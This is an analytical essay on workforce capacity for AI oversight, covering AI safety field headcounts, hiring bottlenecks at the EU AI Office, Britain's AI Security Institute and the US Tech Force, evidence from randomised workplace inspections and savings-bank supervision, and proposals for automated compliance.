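In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, announced a $23 million training academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to reach 400,000 teachers in five years, at less than $60 each. That could pay for online materials and some workshops, but not for substitutes while teachers attend a long course.

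It is also unclear how much 20 hours would achieve. The Pakistani physicians who took a course of that length still did worse when ChatGPT gave them wrong advice. Regular time with colleagues to compare pupils' work and try out new assignments may be more useful to teachers than a single course, particularly since the AI tools will have changed by the next school year.

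## Recruiting for non-technical posts: shortages, applicants and pay

About 500 people worked full time on the non-technical side of AI safety in 2025, up from 100 in 2022, according to Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The technical side grew from 300 to about 600 over the same period. The non-technical group mostly does policy research, governance and advocacy. It is a tiny part of the workforce that might have to manage AI's effects, since Germany alone might need 1,250 extra caseworkers even if AI displaced workers slowly. But employers in the field have described their hiring problems in some detail, and governments face several of the same problems.

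### How good the count is

McAleese listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations. For each one, he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then guessed its number of full-time equivalents.

McAleese guessed that GovAI, a London organisation that researches AI policy and trains people to work on it, had 40 people, which matches the year-end figure in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). But he guessed that Britain's AI Security Institute had only 25 non-technical staff, when it had about 160. Correcting this would raise the non-technical total to about 635. His published list also omits Anthropic's policy staff, 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact and the Institute for Law & AI.

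He also seems to have sorted people mostly by employer, not by job. He counts MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, as 20 technical staff, though some of them presumably handle admissions and payroll. The number of non-technical staff is therefore probably well above 500.

Readers noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were higher than his old ones. One suggested that he might still be missing enough technical researchers to raise their total by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations this time, and that his new method assumes each organisation always had its current number of staff, which inflates the figures for early years. His reply explains the revisions but does not show that the 2025 figure is complete.

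Growth from 100 to 500 in three years is about 70% a year. The trend McAleese fitted to his own data is only about 30% a year, so much of the jump probably comes from the longer list. At 30% a year, the non-technical field would have reached about 650 people in 2026. The 80,000 Hours figure of around 1,000 for alignment and control is well above McAleese's 600, but it does not update the count of policy staff.

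### Why hundreds of applicants can be too few

GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, and 81 people took part in its three-month fellowships (74 according to its director's introduction). That is about 220 applications per place. Operations jobs in AI safety often draw hundreds of applicants too, but employers say almost none are suitable.

Application numbers overstate the supply of people. If 200 people each apply for the same 20 jobs, every employer receives 200 applications, but there are only ten people per job. An employer that makes its offer late may find that all its preferred candidates have taken other jobs. Chatbots have probably also raised application numbers by making applications quicker to write, as they have with court filings.

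Large numbers of applications also make careful selection harder. Spending five minutes on each of GovAI's 18,000 applications would take 1,500 hours, a year's work for one person, before any interviews. Even the best hiring tests predict job performance only moderately well, so a programme that rejects more than 99% of applications is almost certainly turning away some able people by chance.

Some fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. This may be because few applicants meet the standard, or because the organisers lack experienced people to supervise more fellows. An outsider cannot tell which from the number of applications.

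### What the jobs involve

Policy staff study possible laws, brief officials, lobby legislators or write safety rules inside AI companies. The hardest people to find seem to be those who understand both the technology and the policy process, and those with long experience in politics. Jobs in Washington or Brussels usually require living there, and government posts may require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. There is little public evidence on policy hiring, and some of it is old. In 2023, for example, Sam Clarke reported that think tanks, charities and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda.

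Operations managers handle contracts, payroll, recruitment and events. Finance and legal staff can come from any industry, but someone who runs a training programme has to know the field. Senior posts, such as head of operations or chief of staff, are the hardest to fill. Candidates with business experience often have little interest in AI safety, while those who care most about it are often quite junior.

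An unfilled senior operations post can stop an organisation from hiring anyone else, because nobody has time to run the recruitment. GovAI lists 11 new operations staff in its report for 2025, including two hiring specialists and a general counsel. With this larger team, it expects to be able to add up to 30 more people over the coming years.

Communications staff turn research into articles, speeches and answers for reporters. Todd thinks people without an AI background can move into this work within a couple of months. GovAI seems to agree, since it designed a new "Applied Track" for people with experience in communications, events, fundraising or operations elsewhere. They spend three months at its offices on a practical project while they learn about AI governance. GovAI calls the demand for such people urgent but does not say how many vacancies there are. If Todd is right, many able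 people outside the field could do communications work, and the main thing missing is a way to bring them in.

Grantmakers read proposals, question applicants and decide which projects get charitable money. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at the American funder Coefficient Giving, counts only 30 to 60 people doing this work for AI safety worldwide. Together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total is $300 million, each is responsible for an average of $5 million to $10 million. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving says that when his team isn't pursuing a good idea, it is probably because nobody has had time to think about it. The sums could grow a lot if Anthropic goes public, because its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the company had filed to do so.

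People disagree about how much experience a grantmaker needs. 80,000 Hours advises becoming an excellent generalist in a field first, but Hazell's first full-time AI safety job after graduate school was at Coefficient Giving. Some critics object that people who fund political advocacy have rarely done any. A reasonable reply is that advocates seldom find out which of their efforts worked, so years of advocacy teach them less about judging results than one might expect. But someone who has worked in a legislature will still be quicker to spot a plan that could never get a vote.

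Funders can grow quickly once they decide to. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team in the same time. Growing much faster might lower the quality of their decisions, since new grantmakers learn from the existing ones.

### Far more trainees in research than in policy or management

Nobody publishes a full count of the people who finish AI safety training programmes. The figures below vary in quality, and the one for policy fellowships is a guess.

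| Training route | People finishing in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research fellowships | 2,000–2,500 | Rough estimate from unpublished research |
| Governance and policy fellowships (about 15–20 programmes) | Mid-hundreds | Guess |
| GovAI's own fellowships | About 100 | GovAI's plan for the year |
| Operations, communications and management | Unknown, probably small | No count |

If "mid-hundreds" means 500, the field trains four or five technical researchers for every policy specialist, but McAleese found almost as many people in non-technical jobs as in technical ones. Managers therefore often come from research, and they may manage poorly even if they were good researchers.

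Even policy trainees seem to outnumber new policy posts. Growth of 30% on a base of 500 people creates 150 posts a year, less than a third of the number of fellows. If the guess of 500 fellows is double the true number, there are still 250 fellows for those 150 posts. Some fellows will go to governments and companies outside McAleese's list, and others will replace people who leave. Even so, a shortage of beginners seems unlikely to be the field's main problem.

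### Four causes of an empty post

"Shortage" can mean at least four different things, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few able people | Posts stay empty after the employer raises pay and advertises widely, and few applicants pass a realistic test of the work | Training |
| Too few funded posts | Applicants pass every test but the employer has no place for them | Money for salaries |
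| Slow selection | Good candidates take other jobs before an offer arrives | Faster procedures |
| Too few senior staff | The employer has money and good junior applicants but nobody to supervise them | Hiring or promoting managers |

The wrong remedy can make recruitment problems worse. If employers lack money for salaries, another fellowship only adds applicants for the same jobs. Employers short of managers may use extra funding to hire junior staff, who then spend their first year waiting for someone to review their drafts.

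Employers could find out fairly cheaply which cause matters most by recording why each post stayed empty and why each finalist did not start. They could also have two people score the same applications separately. If the scores differed a lot, that would show that chance was deciding many of the results.

A fellowship could also track applicants it narrowly rejected, for example by comparing the last 20 people admitted with the first 20 rejected if their scores were almost the same. If the rejected group does equally good work a year later, the fellowship was turning away able people. If few of them have found a job in the field, the fellowship would also need to find out whether they lacked ability, training or an employer with a funded post.

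The evidence so far points mostly to a shortage of senior staff at AI safety organisations. Because they have so few managers, these organisations often look for juniors who need almost no supervision. If one manager can supervise four juniors, a missing manager means five empty posts. The employer may never advertise the four junior posts, in which case they do not appear in any count of vacancies.

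Most of this evidence comes from a few organisations that publish a lot about their own hiring. An employer may also find it easier to call applicants unsuitable than to admit that its selection process is poor. Government hiring is better documented, and that evidence more strongly supports slow selection as an explanation.

### The EU AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute

In 2025 the EU's AI Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 a year, and its staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament quoted by Transformer, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but do not compete with what AI experts earn. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. Low pay therefore explains a lack of engineers better than it explains a lack of operations staff, though an experienced competition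 lawyer may also earn more in private practice.

The AI Office can employ only EU citizens. This rule severely limits its search for AI researchers, because many of the best European researchers have moved to the United States or prefer to work in cities such as London or Paris. It matters less for lawyers, since most experts in EU law are probably EU citizens.

The European Commission also faces political pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff. In a vacancy notice for a legal officer, the European Commission (2026) "strongly" encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, but reserves no posts for them. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, told Transformer that he doubts there is a formal quota.

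The recruitment procedure is slow. Applicants have to register in a central database, pass a multiple-choice test and attend an interview, and passing does not guarantee a job. They must know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough to do the work. The AI Office invited technology specialists and administrative assistants to apply in March 2024. It was still recruiting them that December, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024).

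The European Commission closed applications for its latest recruitment round on 8 September 2026 and hopes to fill the posts during 2027. A successful applicant could therefore wait about four to 15 months to start. A legal officer would then spend nine months of the one-year first contract on probation. Someone with a secure job and a family would have good reason to hesitate.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates have taken other jobs while they waited. Recruitment also seems to have been delayed overall. In September 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160, but in July 2026 it had 145. However, some recruits may have replaced people who left, including at least two who moved to AISI in 2025.

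AISI grew to about 250 people within two years of its launch. It can pay more than a normal civil service salary, and it advertises that it can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy.

The British example is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of these exemptions. AISI started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and it has no law to enforce. Its offer on nationality mentions only technical roles, so a Canadian applying to be a policy adviser may face ordinary civil service rules.

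### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force recruits mostly early-career engineers, but its results are also useful for other posts because it offers good pay but must still follow federal hiring rules. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. The older US Digital Corps starts its fellows in Washington at $86,000.

More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) put formal applications at 6,000 in February 2026. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), had said the first 1,000 recruits might be in place by the end of March.

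In May, only ten people had started work. The number rose to about 60 in June and about 500 in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

A lack of qualified applicants does not explain the delay. Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies on 2 June that OPM had 3,529 qualified candidates they could hire immediately, 1,829 in technology and 1,700 in other fields. But agencies pay the salaries themselves, so some may have lacked money for new staff. A record of how many posts each agency had approved would help to distinguish tight budgets from slow procedures as causes of the delay.

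Hiring procedures were part of the problem. Kupor calls federal hiring a "heavyweight process". Agencies were not used to choosing people from a central list, and their personnel offices were unsure which rules applied. Dawn Zimmer, the chief information officer at the Department of Energy, said that bringing people on board takes a long time even after they are chosen. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal programme on cloud security, wrote that the legal preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency then temporarily put him on leave, which may discourage other officials from explaining what slows hiring.

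The US Tech Force has recruited 500 people in under a year, a good result compared with earlier efforts. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* reports about 250 hires for President Biden's AI Talent Surge between October 2023 and October 2024, and 70 fellows for the Digital Corps in 2024. But federal agencies lost almost 20,000 technology workers in 2025, many of them young, and the Tech Force has so far replaced only about one in 40 of them.

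New recruits are also the easiest staff to dismiss. About a quarter of the federal government's AI job advertisements had appeared in 2024 or later, according to Brookings, so many of the people hired were still on probation when the cuts began in February 2025. To attract applicants from secure jobs, the government now has to persuade them that it will not make such cuts again.

Tech Force posts last only two years. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a new House bill that would make it easier for fellows to stay. Keeping them could ease the shortage of senior staff, since some of today's juniors would be ready to supervise others in a few years.

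### Proposals to change federal pay and hiring

The America First Policy Institute blames pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make recruits sell shares in technology companies. Ordinary federal salaries stop at $195,200 and even senior ones at about $250,000. It says the median software engineer at AI companies earns more than $500,000. It makes three main proposals for recruitment:

- Congress would give the Tech Force $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's salary. For 1,000 fellows at $150,000 each, a third is exactly $50 million, but at $200,000 each it would be $67 million.
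- A part-time Tech Force Reserve would let people work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. The Pentagon would run a $100 million pilot.
- A "Highly Qualified AI Experts" scheme would let an agency hire up to 20 people outside the normal rules on hiring and pay.

The salary subsidy is the most useful of these for ordinary posts, because it gives an agency a reason to use the candidates already on OPM's list. The special scheme for experts makes more sense for a few senior specialists. It would do little for a press officer or caseworker, whose private-sector salary is probably well below the federal cap.

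A reserve could bring in people who would never give up their private jobs, but it creates conflicts of interest. A reservist might test an AI model for the government while working for its developer or a rival. The Tech Force already has a milder version of this problem. OPM lists OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Palantir among the Tech Force's partner companies, which can lend managers to the government. The Justice Department has allowed those managers to keep deferred pay from their companies, which worries some ethics experts.

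Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, doubts that pay alone keeps experienced technologists out of government. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* reports that about 11,000 experienced technologists have expressed interest in public service through her organisation. She suggests that agencies ask whether they could hire an interested person within two months. This test is useful because agencies can apply it at no cost, and those that fail it will lose candidates whatever salary they offer.

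### Where chief AI officers go afterwards

Since 2023, most large federal agencies have had a chief AI officer to coordinate their use of AI and manage its risks. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 people who had left the role and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers and rarely led to new ones.

Greg Barbaccia, who held the related post of federal chief information officer, fits this pattern. *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026) reported in July that he planned to return to Palantir, the data company.

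The Brookings study covered only 27 people, too few to show how the role affects careers in general. Its finding should reassure candidates who fear that government service would end a private career, but it is less encouraging for governments that hope outsiders will stay permanently after a few years in office. It also means that departing officials may soon be selling to former colleagues, so agencies need clear rules on such moves.

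### What fellowships achieve

Fellowships offer another way into government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with expertise in AI and other technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress. Because these programmes fund their fellows, a congressional office can gain an expert without paying another salary. This makes up for a lack of funded posts for a year or two, but the office must then pay the salary itself if it wants the fellow to stay.

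GovAI's fellows do a supervised research project and attend seminars with experts. GovAI reports that about 60% of former fellows are in a longer-term AI governance job a year after finishing. Most of the others are studying, in temporary roles or in other fields. If the 2025 fellows do equally well, about 49 of the 81 will be in such jobs a year after finishing. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but this figure is not directly comparable because it covers a wider field and may include temporary jobs.

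Neither percentage measures the effect of the training. GovAI chose its fellows from 18,000 applications, and many of those fellows would probably have found a job in the field anyway. The same problem would apply to a high placement rate at Horizon or TechCongress, which also select their fellows. A fair estimate would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

Competition for places at GovAI eased between 2024 and 2025. Applications nearly doubled, but places rose from 36 to 81, so applications per place fell from about 270 to 220. By contrast, the NobleReach Foundation, which places young technologists in public service, had 250 applicants for 20 places in its first year and 3,000 applicants two rounds later.

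Training people who already work in government may be easier than hiring newcomers. An agency lawyer who takes a part-time course, for example, needs no new post, security clearance or move to another city. GovAI runs a 12-week online course that people can take alongside their jobs. Only 16 people completed it in 2025, but GovAI planned an autumn 2026 round for congressional and executive branch staff and think tank researchers.

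## Whether more staff produce better oversight

The staffing estimates for AI regulators, review teams and job centres all assume that more staff produce better results. German job centres did better with more caseworkers, but a regulator has a harder task because it must change the behaviour of firms that may not want to change.

Comparing agencies is a poor way to test whether more staff produce better oversight. Governments send more inspectors to places with more problems, so heavily inspected factories can look more dangerous than uninspected ones. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not inspectors visit, which can make inspections look more effective than they are. The most useful studies avoid both problems by using differences in oversight that arose by chance or accident. None is about AI, and the best come from workplace safety, pollution control and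 banking.

### Random workplace inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen (*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, 2012). Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied.

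The study measured injuries by compensation claims instead of employers' own injury logs because inspectors often tell firms to keep better logs. The logs then show more injuries even if the workplace has become safer.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) called randomised trials the "gold standard" of evidence. The US Department of Labor rated this study's evidence only "moderate", because the researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery and had to find a comparison group themselves. That rating seems right, though the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

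A larger study examined a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 especially dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports that selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by only 3% over about four years. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). For workplaces that inspectors visited, the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection.

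In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel raised their estimate of the programme's effect to 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. The extra year explains some of the difference. The correction for later inspections probably explains some too, because 24% of the workplaces not chosen in a given year were inspected within the next three years anyway, which makes the effect look smaller unless researchers correct for it.

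Each federal inspection cost about $3,400. If an inspector costs $170,000 a year including overheads, the same money pays for 50 inspections, which would prevent between 40 and 120 serious injuries over the following years. Even the lower number is a good return. But the inspected workplaces had two to four times the average injury rate, and an additional inspector would probably visit somewhat safer ones. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. An agency might therefore gain as much from an analyst who improves the list of workplaces to inspect as from a large increase in inspectors.

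### When more inspections changed little

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had less encouraging results. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator to inspect a random set of industrial plants more often. These plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution limits, but their average pollution did not fall significantly. The regulator was also no more likely to impose costly penalties on them.

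Part of the explanation is that the regulator was already choosing which plants to inspect most often, so the extra visits went largely to plants with less to correct. Half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. Even so, the regulator's information about pollution was poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

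Levine's testimony also lists three American studies from 1979 to 1991 that found no link between safety inspections and injuries. These studies did not use random selection, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. The Gujarat result is still a strong argument against judging an AI regulator by how many companies it contacts.

### American savings banks without supervisors

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) describes the effectiveness of bank supervision as "hotly debated". Some of the clearest evidence comes from an accident in 1983.

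That year, the Federal Home Loan Bank responsible for savings banks in Texas and four other states moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. The relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they divided almost 500 savings banks between them. A few years later, three banks per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

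Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment. The rules stayed the same for all the federally chartered savings banks they studied, so they could isolate the loss of supervision. Compared with banks in other districts, the unsupervised ones:

- increased risky property investments by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points of their assets on average, and by more than 7 points by the end of 1985
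- grew 15% to 21% faster
- made more use of accounting tricks that hid how little capital they had.

The region's oil boom could have caused some of this. But savings banks in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in Missouri, a similar state under a different supervisor. Commercial banks in the affected district, which had other supervisors, showed no such increase in risk.

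In early 1986, other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week inspection campaign, and the extra risk-taking stopped growing. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the gap in supervision led to about 24 more bank failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. This figure is rough because they assumed that the relationship between risk and failure was the same in this district as in others. Even if the true cost was a hundredth of their estimate, it would be about $1.5 million for each person who resigned.

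The study shows what happens when supervision almost disappears, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of adding ten people to a supervisor that already works. Kandrac and Schlusche cite research by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues that found no relationship between the number of bank examiners and how lenient they were. The timing was also unusually bad, because Congress had just allowed savings banks to make kinds of property loans that few of their managers understood. That may be the closest parallel with AI, where companies are also trying new and risky things faster than supervisors can learn about them.

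### Pahlka's case against procedure

Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, thinks governments often fail because of accumulated procedure. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) describes how reasonable rules become more rigid as they pass down a hierarchy. Under one federal law, software teams are supposed to choose the relevant security controls from a list of about 300. In practice, they often have to implement all of them, which can add months or years. Officials who approve the software may not know which controls matter and risk blame if they leave one out, so adding approvers adds more people who can refuse approval.

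Extra staff can slow work down, as happened at California's unemployment agency when it hired quickly to deal with the pandemic backlog in 2020. Richardson and Pahlka (2020), in *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations*, found that learning to process claims took six months and involved an 800-page manual. Experienced staff had stopped processing claims to train the newcomers, so productivity on important tasks fell. Recalculating a claim took two to five times as long. The agency had added 515 people to that team but had no work for them, because the tasks needed more senior staff.

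A new call centre had the same problem. The agency was answering more calls, but in one week the centre's staff answered 167,443 and resolved at most 1.4% of them at the first attempt. Almost all of the resolved calls were requests to reset a password.

Automating most identity checks was expected to help far more than hiring. The agency sent about 24,000 new claims a day for manual processing, mostly to check identities. An experienced processor could handle 24 a day, so the agency would have needed about 1,000 of them. Richardson and Pahlka expected an automated identity service to handle 78% of these claims, which would reduce the number of processors needed to about 220. The manual checks caught only 804 impostors among 183,167 cases in three months, and appeals overturned about half of the agency's identity decisions. But the agency could not simply stop checking identities, because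 there was evidence of organised fraud that the existing checks were missing.

Pahlka's argument leaves room for hiring. In Senate testimony, Pahlka (2024) named two ways to build capacity: having more of the right people and putting fewer burdens on them. Pahlka and Greenway (2024) put hiring the right people and firing the wrong ones ahead of cutting procedure in their list of reforms. Even in California, Richardson and Pahlka wanted more staff to check identities and open mail, because new hires could be useful immediately in those jobs.

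Pahlka complains that governments have too few technologists, and that lawyers, compliance officers and oversight bodies far outnumber them. This is a problem for proposals to expand the non-technical workforce, since many of its members would be lawyers and compliance officers. However, Pahlka is writing about governments' own use of technology. A lawyer in Brussels who questions OpenAI about a hacking incident does not hold up a government software project. Her objection applies more strongly to Amodei's proposal that advanced models should need approval before release, because each extra sign-off would delay a product.

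### Small teams, innovation and capture

A related view is that a few experts achieve more than a large staff, and Pahlka's experience in California gives it some support. She recalls that only a handful of the agency's 5,000 people understood even individual parts of its computer systems, and nobody understood the whole. A small outside team found the worst bottlenecks in six weeks. Another thousand inexperienced people would probably not have found them.

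But that team did not process the claims. The agency used the team's model to draw up its own plan to clear the backlog within four months, and that plan still depended on experienced staff. The two savings bank supervisors who remained in 1983 may have been excellent, but they could not watch 500 banks. A small expert team is best for designing a test or redesigning a process, while routine checks need enough people. None of these studies tests whether ten experts do better than 30 ordinary officials on the same budget.

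Others worry that larger regulators slow useful innovation. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser) found that banks under closer supervision had lower-risk loans without lower growth or profits. The California inspections did not detectably harm firms either, but the results were consistent with anything from an 8.4% fall in sales to an 8.8% rise. Neither study could count products that companies never tried to build, the loss that critics of AI regulation fear most.

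The effect of more staff on innovation also depends on whether a company must wait for permission. A safety inspector can visit a factory while it keeps working, but a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has assessed it, so too few staff can cause delay. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and typical approval times fell by roughly half over the following decade. Extra reviewers shortened the queue because the rules already required approval, but hiring them would not resolve an objection to requiring approval in the first place.

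Those fees raise the concern about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. More staff may not help if they all hope to work for those firms or depend on them for money. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this financial dependence in Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

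This reform changed incentives without relying on more auditors, which supports the critics' view that headcount alone is not enough. But the savings bank case shows that even supervisors with a conflict of interest can be better than almost none. The savings banks owned the regional bank that employed their supervisors, yet risk-taking rose sharply when the supervisors left. The staff who came from other districts in 1986 had fewer local ties. Enforcement actions rose 76% that year from the year before, and staff referred more than 500 cases for criminal investigation. An AI regulator could likewise rotate its staff between companies, although they would lose some detailed knowledge each time.

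### Staff without powers and powers without staff

Comparing Britain's AI Security Institute with the EU's AI Office looks like a natural way to test whether staff or legal powers matter more. The British institute has more than three times as many people as the AI Office's two enforcement units, but it cannot compel companies to do anything. The AI Office has had strong powers since August 2026.

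| | AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| How it gets access to models | Companies agree | It can demand access |
| A fast result in 2026 | Test results on Mythos six days after its announcement | First formal requests three weeks after its powers began |
| Main effect so far | Advice on cyber defences, and a warning that reached the prime minister | Companies must answer questions on security and copyright |
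| Can it order a company to change a model? | No | Yes, but it has not visibly done so |

The institute has produced findings quickly and persuaded ministers to listen, but its access to models depends on developers' goodwill. If a developer refused to share its next model, the institute could not test it, however many evaluators it hired.

The AI Office can penalise such a refusal. Christoph puts the maximum fine for withholding information or access at 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million. But these powers did not immediately give the Office good information. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. According to a Euractiv headline, OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. The two accounts could both be true if the notification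 came after the post. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, so the Office may need good lawyers before it can use its strongest powers.

The comparison cannot show whether staff or powers matter more, because the two bodies also differ in budget, purpose and hiring rules, and one has had its powers for only four months. Neither body has shown that its work made an AI model safer.

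The AI Office's history is more informative because its powers changed in August 2026, while its staff numbers changed little that summer. About the same number of people could then demand information they could previously only ask for. A finished investigation would help show whether they have enough time to read the answers and act on them.

### When an extra official adds most

Staff, powers and information multiply each other's effects. Suppose AI companies commit 100 serious breaches a year. A regulator notices 30% of them, can prove half of those, and gets companies to correct 40% of the breaches it proves, which is six breaches. If more staff raise the share it notices to 60%, the number corrected rises to 12.

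If better access to evidence and stronger powers let the regulator prove 90% of the breaches it notices and get 80% of those corrected, the same extra staff would raise the number of corrected breaches from about 22 to 43. That increase is more than three times what they would achieve at the weaker regulator. If companies could ignore every order, the extra staff would achieve nothing. These percentages are invented, but the savings bank and Gujarat studies suggest four conditions that make a new official more useful.

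**Legal authority.** Savings banks had federal examiners as well as supervisors. The examiners checked the accounts but could not order a bank to correct them. Most examiners stayed in 1983, yet risk-taking rose. This suggests that legal authority matters, but examinations also fell by 28%, and Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, attribute the damage to the loss of both authority and examinations.

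The Gujarat regulator could visit plants but knew little about which ones polluted most. For AI, useful access includes test results, incident records and the model itself. Officials who see only what a company chooses to publish will mostly find problems the company is willing to disclose.

**Technical colleagues.** In 2017 a young programmer named Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, then applied for a job there. Personnel staff rejected him because they did not recognise the technical terms on his CV, and advised him to sell computers for a few years. He got the job only after senior officials intervened repeatedly. A lawyer who has to judge an AI company's safety report without a technical colleague could make the same kind of mistake. The evidence that non-technical staff need technical colleagues is mostly individual cases like this one,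 with no experiments.

Effective oversight depends partly on political backing. The Dallas office struggled to replace its supervisors partly because the Reagan administration was cutting government staff. Supervision recovered when the head of the national board persuaded the other districts to lend staff. Officials also need support after they find a problem, since a minister who fears a trade dispute can leave a well-prepared case unsigned.

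By these tests, Britain's institute would probably gain more from a legal right to examine advanced models than from another 50 staff. The AI Office already has that right, so another evaluator or case lawyer should be more valuable there than at the British institute, provided the Commission is willing to act on the cases they prepare.

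## How much of this work AI could do itself

Instead of hiring another case lawyer, the AI Office could buy an AI system that reads and drafts documents as a case lawyer would. AI that can transform society should also be able to do much of society's paperwork. If such systems keep improving, regulators, courts and job centres might need fewer extra staff than they seem to, or might need them for only a few years.

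### Automated compliance

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier tend to disagree about how strictly governments should regulate AI, but in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) they agree that AI will do much of the work of obeying the rules. They call this "automated compliance". An AI agent could test a developer's models, watch for security incidents, file transparency reports and write to the regulator. Governments could use AI to answer companies' questions about the rules almost at once, and to draft many more versions of a rule than officials have time for.

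*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that AI systems can realistically comply with AI rules only through algorithms that run all the time. But it acknowledges that researchers have yet to specify how those algorithms would work.

O'Keefe and Frazier describe three kinds of compliance work that AI agents will not make much cheaper. Agents that work on a computer cannot guard a data centre. Some safety tests need people to try to make a model misbehave. And if a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model, better AI does not shorten the wait.

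The savings from automating regulatory tasks would mostly go to companies. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on these tasks, equivalent to about 13 people in a firm of 1,000 equally paid staff. Automating that work would not directly reduce the number of people a regulator needs, and could increase it if companies send longer reports because they cost so little to write.

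O'Keefe and Frazier also propose "automatability triggers", which would delay a law until AI can do the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law requiring permission to export models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the commerce secretary finds a tool that can identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with no more than 1% false alarms and 1% misses.

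Suppose developers submit 1,000 models and ten are dangerous. A tool that barely meets this standard would flag about ten harmless models along with the ten dangerous ones, and someone would have to investigate all 20. The Department of Commerce would also need experts to confirm the error rates before the law could take effect. So the trigger could greatly reduce costs for small companies, but the government would still need skilled staff.

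The greater danger is that a harmful model arrives before the compliance tool does, and the law takes effect too late. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this, and in their shorter LawAI article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, they also concede that it is hard to say when automated compliance will arrive.

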